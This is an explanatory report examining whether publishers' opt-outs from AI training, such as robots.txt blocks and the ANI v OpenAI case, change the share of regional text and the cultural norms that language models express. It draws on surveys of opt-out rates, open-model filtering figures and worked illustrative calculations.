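# Creator opt-outs and the cultural norms of language models

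## What does it mean to say that opt-outs change a model's norms?

Creator opt-outs are signals that owners of websites and copyrighted works use to tell AI developers not to train models on their content. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from very large collections of text. What they can tell users about a place, including what people there think is right or wrong, comes largely from that text. Some writers on AI policy therefore worry that if many publishers in one region opt out, models may learn about that region mainly from people who live elsewhere, and may answer local users' moral questions by foreign standards. No study has yet tested this by removing a region's opted-out text from a model's training data and measuring the model's norms, so each step of the argument needs its own evidence.

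### The ANI case and the argument drawn from it

The worry starts with an Indian lawsuit. Asian News International (ANI), one of India's largest news agencies, supplies text and video to broadcasters and publishers across South Asia (Guadamuz 2026, *OpenAI wins first battle in ongoing Indian copyright lawsuit*). ANI sent OpenAI a legal notice in September 2024, according to Scroll's *Delhi HC seeks OpenAI's response to ANI suit*, and sued in the Delhi High Court that November, alleging that the company had used its articles without permission to train and run ChatGPT. At the first hearing, OpenAI's counsel told the judge that the company had blocklisted ANI's web domain in October and would exclude it from future training. The court recorded that statement in its order in *ANI Media Pvt Ltd versus Open AI Inc & Anr* (2024).

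*AI training opt outs reinforce global power asymmetries*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, treats the company's blocklisting of ANI's site as a warning, although dropping a site when the agency objects looks like a reasonable compromise. AI systems learn about the world from their training data, so the author reasons that if regional news organisations such as ANI keep opting out, the data will grow steadily more Western and models will depict other cultures as outsiders see them. The author expects the skew to compound, because a model that works better on Western material attracts more Western users, whose conversations feed the next round of training. The essay does not dispute that publishers may have a valid copyright claim, and it proposes remedies such as diversity quotas and collective licensing.

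An Indian government committee raised a similar concern in its December 2025 working paper on copyright policy, *One nation one license one payment*. The paper rejects an opt-out system for India partly because widespread refusals could leave developers without broad and representative data. The committee proposed a mandatory blanket licence instead (European Innovation Council and SMEs Executive Agency, *Generative AI & Copyright Licensing*, 2025).

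The ANI case is an awkward example of a creator opt-out because ANI never opted out. SCC Online's *Delhi HC's Threefold Test for AI Training* recounts that Justice Amit Bansal, when he refused the agency an interim injunction on 24 July 2026, observed that it could have blocked OpenAI's crawlers from its site and admittedly had not. OpenAI did the blocking itself in October 2024, the same month ANI offered it a licence for $7.5 million, so ANI wanted at least in part to be paid. The effect on the training data is the same whoever does the blocking, but the difference matters a good deal when forecasting how many creators will leave, since some of those who object would stay for a fee. ANI has appealed, and the next hearing is listed for 5 December 2026, according to Business Standard's *Delhi High Court seeks OpenAI reply on ANI challenge to copyright ruling* (2026).

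### How text becomes a norm

Developers train a language model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, software cuts a huge body of text into tokens (words or fragments of words), and the model repeatedly predicts the next token from the ones before it. For each token x_t the model gives a probability p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}), and training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the average of −log p as small as possible. This quantity is larger when the model gave the actual next token a lower probability. The procedure doesn't mark any sentence as true or decent. If stories that begin with a woman leaving her husband mostly go on to describe her family's shame, the model learns to predict shame after that opening. If the stories differ by country, the model can learn that too, and a place name or a change of language will shift its predictions.

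A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. In the second stage, post-training, developers tune it on example answers and then on judgements of its own answers by human raters or by other models following written guidelines. The raters and guidelines introduce their own norms, so a model may have learned one attitude to divorce in pretraining and learned to express another in post-training.

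A chatbot can also draw on text without training on it, by fetching web pages when a user asks a question and basing its reply on them. This technique is called retrieval-augmented generation, and it means that a publisher that refuses only training may still shape what a chatbot tells its users. The difference between training and retrieval was important in the Delhi case. Intepat's *ANI vs OpenAI Judgment* explains that ANI's sample articles were newer than the training data of the models at issue, so ChatGPT's answers about them probably came from live retrieval. OpenAI says it has blocked ANI's site for both training and retrieval.

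Most opt-outs use robots.txt, a website file that lists which pages automated visitors may fetch. A site owner can name a particular AI crawler in it, such as GPTBot, the program that collects pages for OpenAI. The file is a request, and a crawler can ignore it. The publisher Ziff Davis argued in a US court that ignoring it amounts to breaking a technical lock, but the judge rejected the argument in a ruling that Sookman (2025) analyses in *Ziff Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling*. European law gives refusals more weight, because Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive lets rightholders reserve their works from text and data mining. OpenAI presents its opt-out as a courtesy. Agrawal (2024), in *ANI Media v. Open AI*, quotes the company's January 2024 statement that training on public web material is fair use, and that it offers publishers a way out "because it's the right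 thing to do".

In this report, a norm is a judgement about right, wrong or proper conduct. The World Values Survey, which has asked people in many countries the same questions for several decades, asks them how far divorce can be justified, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). Researchers can ask a model the same question. If one model answers 8 and another answers 3, they express different norms, even if both can give the same divorce statistics.

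### Four links

The claim that opt-outs change a model's norms is true only if four conditions hold: creators in a region opt out, their text leaves the training data, the remaining text expresses different norms, and the finished model's answers change as a result. Any one of these conditions can fail while the others hold.

The first link depends on a comparison between regions, because a region's share of the data falls only if its creators withdraw more than creators elsewhere do. The LessWrong essay assumes that publishers in developing countries are increasingly opting out, but gives no count. There are reasons to expect the opposite in some places. The Indian committee, for instance, thought small creators often do not know that they can opt out and have no way to check whether anyone respected their choice.

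Even a firm refusal may remove little text. Rasin (2025) points out that an opt-out attached to a website does not cover copies on other people's sites, while one attached to an individual work usually depends on embedded metadata, which is unreliable. Copies on other sites are a particular problem for a news agency, because its subscribers republish its stories. ANI evidently saw this, since it asked the court to block ChatGPT's access to its works wherever ANI or its subscribers had published them, whereas OpenAI's promise covered only one domain.

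The effect of an opt-out depends on when it happens as well as where the publisher is. The Delhi court recorded training cut-offs of April 2022 for GPT-4 and April 2024 for GPT-4o. Both dates are before the blocklisting, so it could not have removed anything from either model. If a developer keeps and reuses its old collections, a publisher's past articles can stay in the data while its new ones are left out. The model still covers the region, but its picture of the region becomes outdated. Caroline De Cock similarly warns in Techdirt's *AI Training* that models without access to recent writing would pick up the social attitudes of older books. Her example is a model trained only on works old enough to be out of copyright, which is a far more drastic restriction than any opt-out so far.

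What counts is therefore effective withdrawal, the share of a region's text that is missing from training once copies, licences, old crawls and crawlers that ignore the signal are taken into account. Some invented numbers show how it works together with the first link. Suppose a training set holds 1,000 documents about marriage in some region, 600 by people who belong to it (insider text) and 400 by others (outsider text). If half of the insider documents disappear and nothing else does, the insider share drops from 60% to 43%, or 300 of 700. If half of the outsider documents disappear too, it stays at 60%. In general, with I insider and O outsider documents and effective withdrawals of w and v, the insider share becomes

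I(1 − w) / [I(1 − w) + O(1 − v)]

and it falls only when w is larger than v. The model still has fewer documents to learn from in both cases, which may hurt its knowledge of the region even where the proportions hold.

The LessWrong essay predicts that opt-outs will make models drift toward outsiders' views, but it also calls domain blocking "more performative than protective", because a news story lives on in aggregators, archives and social media. If the stories survive there, models can still learn from them, and the case for the predicted drift is much weaker. The two claims are easiest to reconcile if opt-outs limit some developers more than others, and the essay does say that large companies can find substitutes through licences and partnerships while small ones cannot. Agrawal similarly argues that OpenAI built its systems before such restrictions existed and that newcomers must now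 do without the material. If so, an Indian start-up building a model for Indian users could lose more Indian text than OpenAI does.

If the text does go, the third link depends on what it contained and what is left. A wire report on a change in divorce law may convey very little about whether people approve of it, whereas advice columns, sermons and family forums are full of such judgements. Losing only the wire reports might therefore leave a model's norms unchanged. But the essay also cites a study of models trained only on Arabic text, which still showed a Western bias because much of that text discussed Western topics. Local news and Twitter posts showed the least Western bias. This gives some support to the idea that regional journalism would be a serious loss, and it shows that text in a region's language is not necessarily about life there. However, the study concerns general cultural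 bias, and the essay reports nothing about moral judgements.

Post-training is the last step between opt-outs and the norms a model expresses. A developer whose guidelines ask for a neutral or permissive tone on divorce may get much the same answer from two models trained on quite different text. The LessWrong author doubts that later training can correct for a skewed corpus on its own, but offers no experiment. If post-training largely determines which norms a model expresses, putting a region's text back into the corpus may not restore that region's norms either.

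### Knowing a norm and expressing it

"The model's norms" can mean three different things, and an opt-out might affect one and leave the others alone.

A model may be able to estimate what people in a region believe. This can be tested by asking it how most Indians would rate divorce on the survey's scale and comparing its estimate with the survey result. Text by outsiders can supply much of the knowledge this requires, since foreign scholars and pollsters write about India at length. Most of the essay's evidence of bias is closest to this category. Its most striking figures come from examinations in traditional Chinese medicine, where Western-developed models scored 35.9% and Chinese-developed ones 78.4%. This large gap in knowledge involves no moral judgement, and the two groups of models differ in many ways besides the presence of Chinese text.

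A model also has default norms, which it expresses when, for example, someone asks whether divorce is justifiable without indicating who or where they are. A region that contributes a small part of the training data probably has little influence on this answer, so withdrawing its data may not change the answer noticeably.

Opt-outs could also change the norms a model expresses when it can tell the user's language or country, for example because the question is in Hindi or the user mentions living in Lucknow. If a region's creators withdrew their work, the effect would most plausibly show here, because the model has to rely on what it has learned about that setting. This is also the outcome that matters most to the region's own users. Researchers use the term "cultural alignment" for how well a model's answers match those of a region's people on the same survey questions, and they can measure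 it with or without cues about the user's language or country.

If a model knows the local norm but does not express it, an instruction in the prompt may be enough to bring it out. If the model has lost that knowledge, the same instruction is likely to produce a stereotype. A poor match with local norms is not always a fault, since someone asking for advice about leaving a violent marriage may be badly served by the majority opinion of their country. Whether a model should adopt local norms is a moral question, separate from whether opt-outs change the norms it has.

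### Why a region is only a rough stand-in for a culture

Nearly all the available evidence groups people and text by country or language, because surveys and web archives do, but a country or a language is not the same as a culture. Indian family law has separate divorce rules for Hindus, Muslims and Christians, and a single national score for India averages over all of them. An average of 5 on the divorce question could mean that nearly everyone is ambivalent, or that half the people answer 1 and the other half 9. A model that answers 5 would match the average in both cases, but in the second almost nobody would share its answer. Grouping by language is no more precise, since Arabic is the language of more than twenty countries and a good deal of Indian writing is in English.

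The same problem affects the word "insider". A Delhi reporter covering a village in Nagaland, in the far north-east, is an insider by nationality but by few other measures. Within a region, the creators who opt out are more likely to be organisations with lawyers and technical staff than people who post on a family forum. An Indian opt-out movement led by the national press could change which Indians a model learns from while leaving the insider share of the data almost unchanged. A comparison of insiders with outsiders would not detect that change.

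## How much of a region's text do opt-outs take out of training data?

Because robots.txt files are public, researchers can measure fairly easily whether a region's creators opt out. They download the files of thousands or millions of websites and count how many disallow AI crawlers. Checking whether the text is then left out of training data is harder because most developers keep their data secret. The best evidence comes from a few open projects that publish what they removed.

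Counts of sites can also mislead. A shop with forty product pages and a newspaper with a million articles each count as one site, but the newspaper supplies far more of the tokens a model learns from.

### Opt-outs on five national webs

Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, surveyed sites on the national web domains of Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany in October 2026. He took the list of sites from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages from which developers build many training datasets. Of the 3,445,751 sites that responded, 45,837 (1.3%) had an opt-out, usually a robots.txt file that barred at least one named AI crawler from the whole site or included a line refusing AI training. The rate was 0.70% in Germany, 2.08% in Poland, 2.94% in Slovakia and 3.82% in the Czech Republic.

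The Czech opt-out rate in these figures is more than five times the German one, mostly because of a single company. Shoptet, a platform for online shops that is popular in the Czech Republic and Slovakia, writes its customers' robots.txt files. Archived copies of 25 shops suggest that in August or early September 2026 it began adding a line that permits search engines and refuses AI training. Owners can change the setting, but the line was on about 60% of the Czech shops when Lawenda looked. He calculates that without this template the Czech rate would drop to 0.84% and the Slovak rate to 0.88%.

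Settings that owners must turn on themselves have much less effect than defaults. The website builder Squarespace lets its customers refuse AI crawlers by ticking an option, and customers had done so on 0.19% of its sites in the survey. Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites, offers a ready-made robots.txt file that blocks AI crawlers. In each of the five countries, at most 2.1% of the sites it serves use the file. On the Polish shop platform IdoSell, where the block applies unless the merchant lifts it, 95% of shops have it. Defaults of this kind produced between 15% and 78% of all opt-outs, depending on the country. Lawenda calls the result "delegated consent". Many of the remaining files also look machine-made. After he grouped files with only trivial differences, individually written ones appeared on no more than 0.44% of sites in any country.

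A national opt-out rate may therefore reflect which shop platform leads the market and be weak evidence of how a culture feels about AI. Differences in the law don't explain the pattern either. Czech copyright law requires online opt-outs to be machine-readable and Slovak law doesn't, yet the two countries have similar rates because Shoptet serves both. The default also mostly affects product descriptions, which are unlikely to contain many judgements about divorce or the duties of children. The line only states a preference and doesn't prohibit crawling, so the pages can still enter Common Crawl, and a developer has to look for the line to respect it.

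Lawenda found that sites on Tranco, a ranking of the world's most visited domains, opted out 3.6 to 13 times as often as unranked sites, depending on the country. The gap remained after he adjusted for platform and country. In Germany, which had the lowest overall rate, 31% of the 131 sites in the world's top 10,000 opted out. Large sites may opt out more because they have more staff to handle it or more to lose, but the data cannot separate these explanations.

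Lawenda's main figures are probably too low because he took his list of sites from Common Crawl, whose crawler, CCBot, obeys robots.txt. Sites that block CCBot rarely enter the archive, so they are mostly missing from both his list and training data drawn from the archive. To measure the error, he drew 10,000 domains at random from the Slovak registry, which publishes all its names. In this sample, 4.30% of reachable sites opted out, compared with 2.94% on the Common Crawl list, so the list misses about a third of Slovak opt-outs. Sites can also have Cloudflare block AI crawlers in its network, which doesn't show up in the files he collected.

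### News sites in richer and poorer countries

News sites have received more attention than any other group, and they opt out far more often than the web as a whole. Opting out is a recent practice. OpenAI published instructions for blocking GPTBot in August 2023. Calvano (2025), in *AI Bots and Robots.txt*, counted almost 125,000 sites with rules for GPTBot by the end of that month and 578,000 by November.

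In *How many news websites block AI crawlers?*, a 2024 Reuters Institute factsheet, Richard Fletcher checked the archived robots.txt files of the 15 most widely used online news sources in each of ten countries. At the end of 2023, 48% of these sources blocked OpenAI's crawlers and 24% blocked Google's AI crawler. The share that blocked OpenAI's crawlers ranged from 79% in the United States to 20% in Mexico and Poland, and outlets in richer countries generally blocked more.

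Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, in *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025), found that the share of reputable news sites blocking AI crawlers rose from 23% in September 2023 to nearly 60% in May 2025. Tobitt's *Eight in ten of world’s biggest news websites now block AI training* (2026) reported that 79% of almost 100 leading British and American news sites blocked at least one training crawler by January 2026.

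Newer counts from Brazil and South Africa are much lower. *The Protocol Gap*, a study of Brazilian news sites, found that 7.2% disallowed at least one AI crawler in November 2025, although three quarters had a robots.txt file where they could have done so. *‘Extraction without compensation’* (Davis, 2026) cites a companion report on 263 South African news sites, which put the share there at 30.4%, up slightly from 29.7% the previous December. Most of the sites that block AI crawlers belong to large publishers.

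| Country | News sites examined | Date | Share blocking | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 15 most used | End of 2023 | 79% (OpenAI) | Reuters Institute |
| Germany | 15 most used | End of 2023 | 60% (OpenAI) | Reuters Institute |
| Mexico, Poland | 15 most used in each | End of 2023 | 20% (OpenAI) | Reuters Institute |
| United Kingdom and United States | Almost 100 leading sites | January 2026 | 79% (any training crawler) | Tobitt |
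| South Africa | 263 sites of all sizes | May 2026 | 30.4% (any AI crawler) | Davis |
| Brazil | News sites nationwide | November 2025 | 7.2% (any AI crawler) | *The Protocol Gap* |

The rows are not fully comparable. A chart in Daily Maverick's *SA news sites block AI scrapers at half the rate* compares the South African figure with the Reuters Institute's figures for richer countries, but the South African sample includes many small outlets and Fletcher's included none. Large sites block more everywhere, so some of that gap must come from the choice of sites. But sampling alone seems unlikely to explain a difference as large as that between 7% and 79%.

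Whether German or Polish sites opt out more depends on which sites are counted. Among all sites in Lawenda's survey, Polish ones opted out more often than German ones. Among leading news sites in 2023, German ones were three times as likely as Polish ones to block OpenAI. The news comparison is more relevant to norms because newspapers, unlike spare-parts shops, print arguments about how people should live.

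Asia is the largest gap in these counts. India is the only Asian country in the Reuters Institute's sample, and its list covers the sites that English-speaking Indians use, so it leaves out the Hindi, Tamil and Bengali press.

The direction of these differences matters more for this inquiry than the exact rates. Few Brazilian publishers opt out, and the share in South Africa has hardly changed, although the LessWrong essay assumed that publishers in developing countries were increasingly opting out. American and British news organisations, which produce much of the English-language web's coverage of other countries, opt out far more often. If developers honoured every opt-out, foreign coverage of Brazil and South Africa would shrink faster in training data than local coverage.

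This could change quickly, as the Shoptet case shows. If a company that hosts most of a country's news sites adopted a similar default, the national opt-out rate could jump within weeks without any editor choosing to opt out.

### Where an opt-out has legal force

The effect of an opt-out depends on whether developers have to respect it, and in the European Union they often do. Article 4 of the EU's copyright directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining, unless the rightholder has expressly reserved that use "in an appropriate manner, such as machine-readable means". The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to identify and respect these reservations.

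A Hungarian court has asked the EU's Court of Justice whether Article 4 applies to training language models, and the case was still pending in October 2026. Opt-outs also have no agreed format, and Lawenda describes national laws and court rulings that differ. Polish law requires a machine-readable format and metadata. A Dutch court found a robots.txt file insufficient because it excluded only certain AI crawlers, while a Hungarian appeal court accepted robots.txt as a valid objection in a case about a search engine. It is also unclear whether a platform's default counts as the rightholder's own decision. If courts decide that it does not, most Czech and Slovak opt-outs could lose their legal effect.

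Outside the EU, a robots.txt file often has no legal force of its own. Columbia Journalism Review's *Cloudflare blocks AI bots from scraping web content without permission* says that ignoring the file is bad manners but not illegal, and the South African report also says that robots.txt is not binding. The American judge in the Ziff Davis case refused to treat the file as a technical lock. Some American companies rely on contract law instead. The law firm FKKS's *Is your site’s robots.txt giving content to AI models for free?* discusses Reddit's lawsuit against Anthropic, which depends on whether Anthropic accepted Reddit's terms of service by collecting its pages.

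The European rule may still help creators outside Europe. A developer that wants to comply has to check the robots.txt files of the sites in its data, and the simplest way is to check every site's file, wherever its publisher is based. The developers of the Swiss model Apertus did this, and their records are the clearest evidence of how much text opt-outs remove.

### From sites to tokens

Large sites opt out more often and supply more text, so opt-outs should remove a larger share of tokens than of sites. *Consent in crisis* (2024), an early audit by Longpre and colleagues, examined the web domains behind three training corpora. According to Lawenda's summary, it found restrictive robots.txt rules on 26.5% of the 2,000 domains that supplied the most tokens, but on only 3.4% of a random sample of domains. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025), by Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues, put the loss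 from opt-outs at 5% to 7% of tokens in April 2024. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025), by Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, similarly found that 25.2% of the thousand most visited websites blocked GPTBot, compared with 13.4% of the top 100,000.

Apertus is a family of open language models built mainly by two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and trained on text in 1,811 languages. *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team applied opt-outs to the training data. They began with two large datasets made from Common Crawl, one in English and one in other languages, and listed the million domains that contributed the most text to each. They then downloaded each site's robots.txt file as of January 2025. If the file blocked all crawlers or any of eleven AI crawlers,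 they deleted every page from that site, including pages that Common Crawl had collected as far back as 2013.

The English educational text shrank by about 8%, from 4.9 trillion tokens to 4.5 trillion. The text in other languages shrank by about 4%, from 47 trillion to 45 trillion. The team does not break the second figure down by language, but reports that the losses fell mainly on European languages with a lot of text online. So the average loss for the remaining languages must have been below 4%, perhaps well below it. A language that depends on a few large sites could still have lost much more if they all opt out.

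This result goes against the essay's prediction. Suppose a corpus is 60% English and 40% other languages. If opt-outs remove 8% of the English text and 4% of the rest, the other languages' share rises slightly to 41%. If a region's people write in a smaller language while foreigners write about it in English, the loss of insider text (w in the earlier formula) would probably be smaller than the loss of outsider text (v), and the insiders' share of the text about the region would rise a little.

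Losses by language are a poor guide to losses by region for countries that publish heavily in English. The Apertus figures count the Times of India, the Daily Maverick and the New York Times all as English, so they cannot show which lost more. Measuring the effect on India, Nigeria or South Africa requires comparing how many tokens local and foreign writing in English lose, and nobody has published that comparison. The news surveys suggest that South African sites would lose less than American ones, but they count sites rather than tokens.

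The 8% and 4% are also estimates that could be off in either direction. They may be too low because the team checked only the largest domains, and because sites that had already blocked Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, were missing from recent crawls before any filtering began. They may be too high for other developers because Apertus, a Swiss model, used a strict rule that excluded a site even if it blocked only OpenAI's GPTBot. Sites blocked GPTBot more often than any other crawler in both datasets, and far fewer named the crawlers of smaller developers, so a company that looks only for its own crawler's name could keep much of what Apertus deleted.

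Even when many newspapers opt out, the loss may be small because news is only a modest part of the web text that models learn from. An analysis cited by the Reuters Institute found that a broad "News and Media" category, which included Wikipedia, made up 13% of the tokens in Google's C4 dataset. When Fan and colleagues removed a further 1,158 news publishers from an English corpus that already respected opt-outs, the corpus shrank by only about 4%. A region could therefore lose most of its professional journalism and still keep nearly all of its tokens, though the remaining text may not express the same norms.

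How developers treat sites that express no preference can matter more than the opt-outs themselves. The Apertus team treated a missing robots.txt file as permission. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) describes the opposite choice for Lucie-7B, an open multilingual model. Its developers cited the EU directive and removed web pages from sites that blocked CCBot in July 2024 or had no robots.txt file. About a quarter of Brazilian news sites have no such file, so applying this rule to them would exclude over three times as many as have refused. In South Africa, it would add another quarter of news sites to the 30% that block. Many owners of sites without the file probably don't know they can opt out, and a rule intended to protect creators would unintentionally remove their text.

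For the second version of Apertus, described in *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) applied the same retroactive opt-outs to new text and extended them to collections of web pages with images. In one such collection, MINT-1T, deleting the sites that had refused removed roughly 2% of the material, while keeping only sites whose robots.txt files the team had on record would have removed about 96%. The team could not apply opt-outs to some image collections because the data recorded where each picture was stored but not the page on which it appeared.

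### How refused text stays in the data

Few developers are known to go as far as the Apertus team in honoring opt-outs. With other developers, opted-out text can stay in the training data for several reasons.

Old crawls probably matter most for text that already exists. Common Crawl follows robots.txt when it visits a site, as Fan and colleagues point out, but it doesn't delete earlier copies when the owner later changes the file. A newspaper that blocked CCBot in 2024 may still have fifteen years of articles in the archive. Developers who want text in smaller languages depend heavily on such archives. Burchell, de Gibert and colleagues (2025), in *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)*, assembled text in 193 languages, mostly from crawls made between 2012 and 2022. They removed pages that robots.txt files disallowed, but they used the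 files stored in those same crawls, so they would have found no rule from a publisher that first blocked AI crawlers after GPTBot appeared in August 2023.

Opted-out text can also enter training data through copies on other sites. Fan and colleagues found republished New York Times articles even in data that fully respected opt-outs. One copy may be enough to cancel the effect of an opt-out, because dataset builders routinely delete duplicates. The HPLT team, for example, kept one document from each group of near-identical pages within a crawl. If five sites carry the same wire story, the finished dataset may contain one copy whether or not the original publisher opts out. A model can sometimes reproduce a passage even without an exact copy in its training data. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) reports that after researchers removed particular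 passages from the training data, the new model could still complete some of them word for word.

Developers who can pay may regain access to opted-out text through licences. Publishers often block crawlers so they can sell access, as ANI's offer to OpenAI suggests, and Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* describes an emerging market for such deals. *Robots.txt as strategic intent*, by the consultancy FT Strategies, found that 60 of 70 large publishers restricted at least one AI crawler by name. A robots.txt file does not show whether its owner has also signed a licence, so a publisher may appear closed to everyone while supplying its whole archive to one developer. Some licences, however, cover only search or live answers and do not return the text to training data.

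Finally, crawlers may ignore robots.txt. Kim and colleagues tested this in 2025 by placing different robots.txt files on servers they controlled and recording what visiting bots did. According to the summary in *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026), the bots' compliance varied by category. Liu et al. (2025) ran a similar test with AI crawlers on their own sites, in *Somesite I Used to Crawl*, and also examined tools that block crawlers outright. Both studies are better at catching careless bots than dishonest ones, because a crawler that pretends to be an ordinary browser is hard to trace to its operator. The share of opt-outs that AI developers as a whole respect therefore remains unknown.

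A crawler that obeys publishers' opt-out files can also get through if the publisher forgot to name it. Publishers' files address 15 bots on average, out of about 75 of interest, according to figures from the company Miso.ai in FIPP's *Building moats and bridges*. Some of the others belong to firms that collect pages and resell the data. In Lawenda's survey, between 20% and 42% of the sites that blocked crawlers by name listed only one operator's crawlers. Network-level blocking, which Cloudflare and others offer, is more effective because it refuses the connection, but it only stops crawlers it recognises and doesn't affect copies already taken.

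### Calculating effective withdrawal

These factors combine into a simple estimate of effective withdrawal:

w = u × c × s

Uptake, u, is the share of the region's tokens that come from sites that opt out. Compliance, c, is the share of those tokens that the developer leaves out of its own collection. Compliance falls when a crawler ignores the opt-out signal, or when the developer keeps an old crawl or buys a licence. The last factor, s, is the share of the excluded text that has no copy elsewhere in the data. Each factor after the first is a share of the text counted by the previous one, so multiplying them doesn't count any text twice.

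Take an imaginary region and assume that sites with 10% of its tokens opt out. Assume also that the developer leaves out half of that text and has older crawls or licences for the rest, and that 60% of what it leaves out exists nowhere else. All three inputs are assumptions, chosen to make the arithmetic easy. Effective withdrawal is then

0.10 × 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.03

or 3% of the region's text. The earlier example had 600 documents about marriage by insiders and 400 by outsiders. Losing 3% of the insider documents and none of the others would lower the insider share from 60% to 59.3%. If outsiders' documents shrank by 5% at the same time, the insider share would rise to 60.5%.

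The loss is larger for kinds of text whose publishers often opt out. If uptake were 60%, roughly the level among reputable news sites, and the other two assumptions stayed the same, the training data would lose 18% of the region's journalism. If the developer complied fully, as the Apertus team tried to, it would lose 36%. The data could then be missing over a third of the region's news but less than 10% of its text overall.

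Only uptake has been measured reasonably well. The Apertus losses of 8% and 4% are estimates of u, because the team set compliance as close to 100% as it could and did not subtract the copies that survived elsewhere. Compliance is known for open projects but is mostly guesswork for commercial ones, whose models most people use. Compliance will also differ between old and new writing, since no developer has an old crawl of an article published after the site blocked crawlers.

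The share without copies, s, probably varies most by type of text. It should be low for a news agency such as ANI, whose subscribers reprint its stories, and close to 100% for a discussion forum that nobody republishes. If the forum blocks crawlers and the developer complies, the training data will lack nearly everything its members write from then on, even though the forum may add very little to a national count of opt-outs.

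## What text is left, and who speaks for the region in it?

People in a region disagree about right and wrong, so the effect of opt-outs depends on whose text leaves the training data as well as on how much. As an invented example, suppose 100 documents discuss whether unmarried couples in a region should live together. The region's publishers wrote 20 of them, and 12 (60%) accept the practice. Other people in the region wrote 60, mostly blog posts, sermons and forum threads, and 12 (20%) accept it. Outsiders wrote the last 20, and 16 (80%) accept it. In total, 40 of the 100 documents accept the practice.

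Now suppose that opt-outs remove 15 of the 80 insider documents. The acceptance rate among all insiders is 30%, so a random 15 would include 4.5 accepting documents on average, and acceptance across the remaining 85 documents would rise from 40% to 41.8% (35.5/85). But if 12 of the 15 came from publishers and 3 from other writers, they would include 7.8 accepting documents, and acceptance would fall from 40% to 37.9% (32.2/85).

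| Documents removed | Insider share of what is left | Acceptance in what is left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 40% |
| 15 insider documents at random | 76.5% | 41.8% |
| 12 from publishers, 3 from other insiders | 76.5% | 37.9% |
| 15 from other insiders, none from publishers | 76.5% | 43.5% |
| 12 from publishers, 3 from other insiders, 5 from outsiders | 81.3% | 35.3% |

In general, if r documents with an acceptance rate of a leave a set of N documents with a rate of m, the new rate is

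(Nm − ra) / (N − r)

which is higher than m only when a is lower than m. The mix moves away from the views of whoever left. The insider share can't show the direction, because it drops to 76.5% whichever insiders go.

The LessWrong essay predicted a drift toward outsiders' views. That happens here when ordinary writers opt out, but not when publishers do, because these publishers hold views closer to the outsiders' than other people in the region do. In a country whose press is more conservative than its public, publishers' opt-outs could cause the predicted drift.

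A model need not reproduce the mix of judgements in its training data. If it always gave the more common judgement, it would reject the practice in every row of the table. If it matched the proportions, its answers would shift by at most a few percentage points. When asked in the local language, it might also draw mainly on the 60 documents by ordinary writers, and post-training could override all of this.

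Nobody can yet fill in such a table for a real region. *FineWeb-CLaR* (Al Ghussin, Gavaller et al., 2026) tried to assign a region to each of the 30.9 billion documents in FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two open datasets made from Common Crawl. It used clues in web addresses, such as national domain endings, and could label only 25.6% of the documents. In the sampled cases where a comparison was possible, even the most confident labels matched the page's declared locale only 41% of the time. The labels also don't show where authors come from. A British expatriate's blog on an Indian domain would count as Indian, while an Indian novelist's site on a .com address might get no label at all. Researchers have therefore studied groups of sites that are easier to identify, chiefly news outlets.

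### Which news sites leave

The news outlets with the best reputations for accuracy are the most likely to opt out. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, collected the robots.txt files of 3,668 outlets rated by the organisation Media Bias/Fact Check. Of the outlets rated high for factual reporting, 55.4% blocked OpenAI's GPTBot, compared with 8.4% of those rated mixed and 3.7% of those rated low. Politically neutral outlets were also more likely to block the crawler (58.0%) than left-leaning (19.6%) or right-leaning ones (4.1%).

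*Is Misinformation More Open?*, by Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues, found a similar gap between reputable news sites and misinformation sites. Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable ones and 9.1% of the misinformation ones disallowed at least one AI crawler. The reputable sites named an average of 15.5 AI crawlers, and the misinformation sites named fewer than one. The two findings aren't fully independent, because both teams used the same organisation's ratings, which mainly cover English-language media.

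Robots.txt files probably exaggerate the difference in crawler access between reputable and misinformation sites, because some sites also refuse the connection. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues requested each home page under the name of ClaudeBot, one of Anthropic's crawlers. Similar shares of the two groups refused, 24.8% of reputable sites and 25.6% of misinformation sites. When the researchers counted only sites that refused both Anthropic crawler names they tried, the reputable sites refused more often, at 16.9% to 9.8%. They did not try other developers' crawler names, so the test can't show whether sites refuse Common Crawl in the same way.

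If accurate and neutral outlets opt out more often, their share of new training data should fall. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared the parts of FineWeb crawled in 2020 and 2025. Tokens from outlets with a high factual rating fell from 0.46% to 0.26%. Text from strongly partisan sites rose from 19.3% to 24.8% on the right and from 18.9% to 22.4% on the left.

These percentages are very unlikely to share a denominator, and the authors don't state either one. If all were shares of the whole dataset, partisan sites would have supplied nearly two fifths of FineWeb's English text in 2020, which is implausible. The partisan figures are more likely shares of the text from sites with a known political leaning. Partisan text increased in every version of the figures, but the size of the increase is uncertain. On a second scale, based on which websites registered Democrats and Republicans shared on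 Twitter, strongly partisan text rose only from 27.7% to 31.0%. In their discussion, the authors report much larger increases, of 54.6% on the left and 43.5% on the right, for a comparison of the periods before and after 2023.

The authors report the trend "without inferring causation", and partisan sites publishing more could also explain it. The timing gives some support to opt-outs as a cause. In September 2022, before the rush to block AI crawlers, 2.6% of politically balanced sites and 3.0% of partisan sites blocked Common Crawl's crawler. By 2025, 18.5% of balanced sites blocked GPTBot, compared with about 7% of partisan ones, and the pattern for Common Crawl's crawler was similar.

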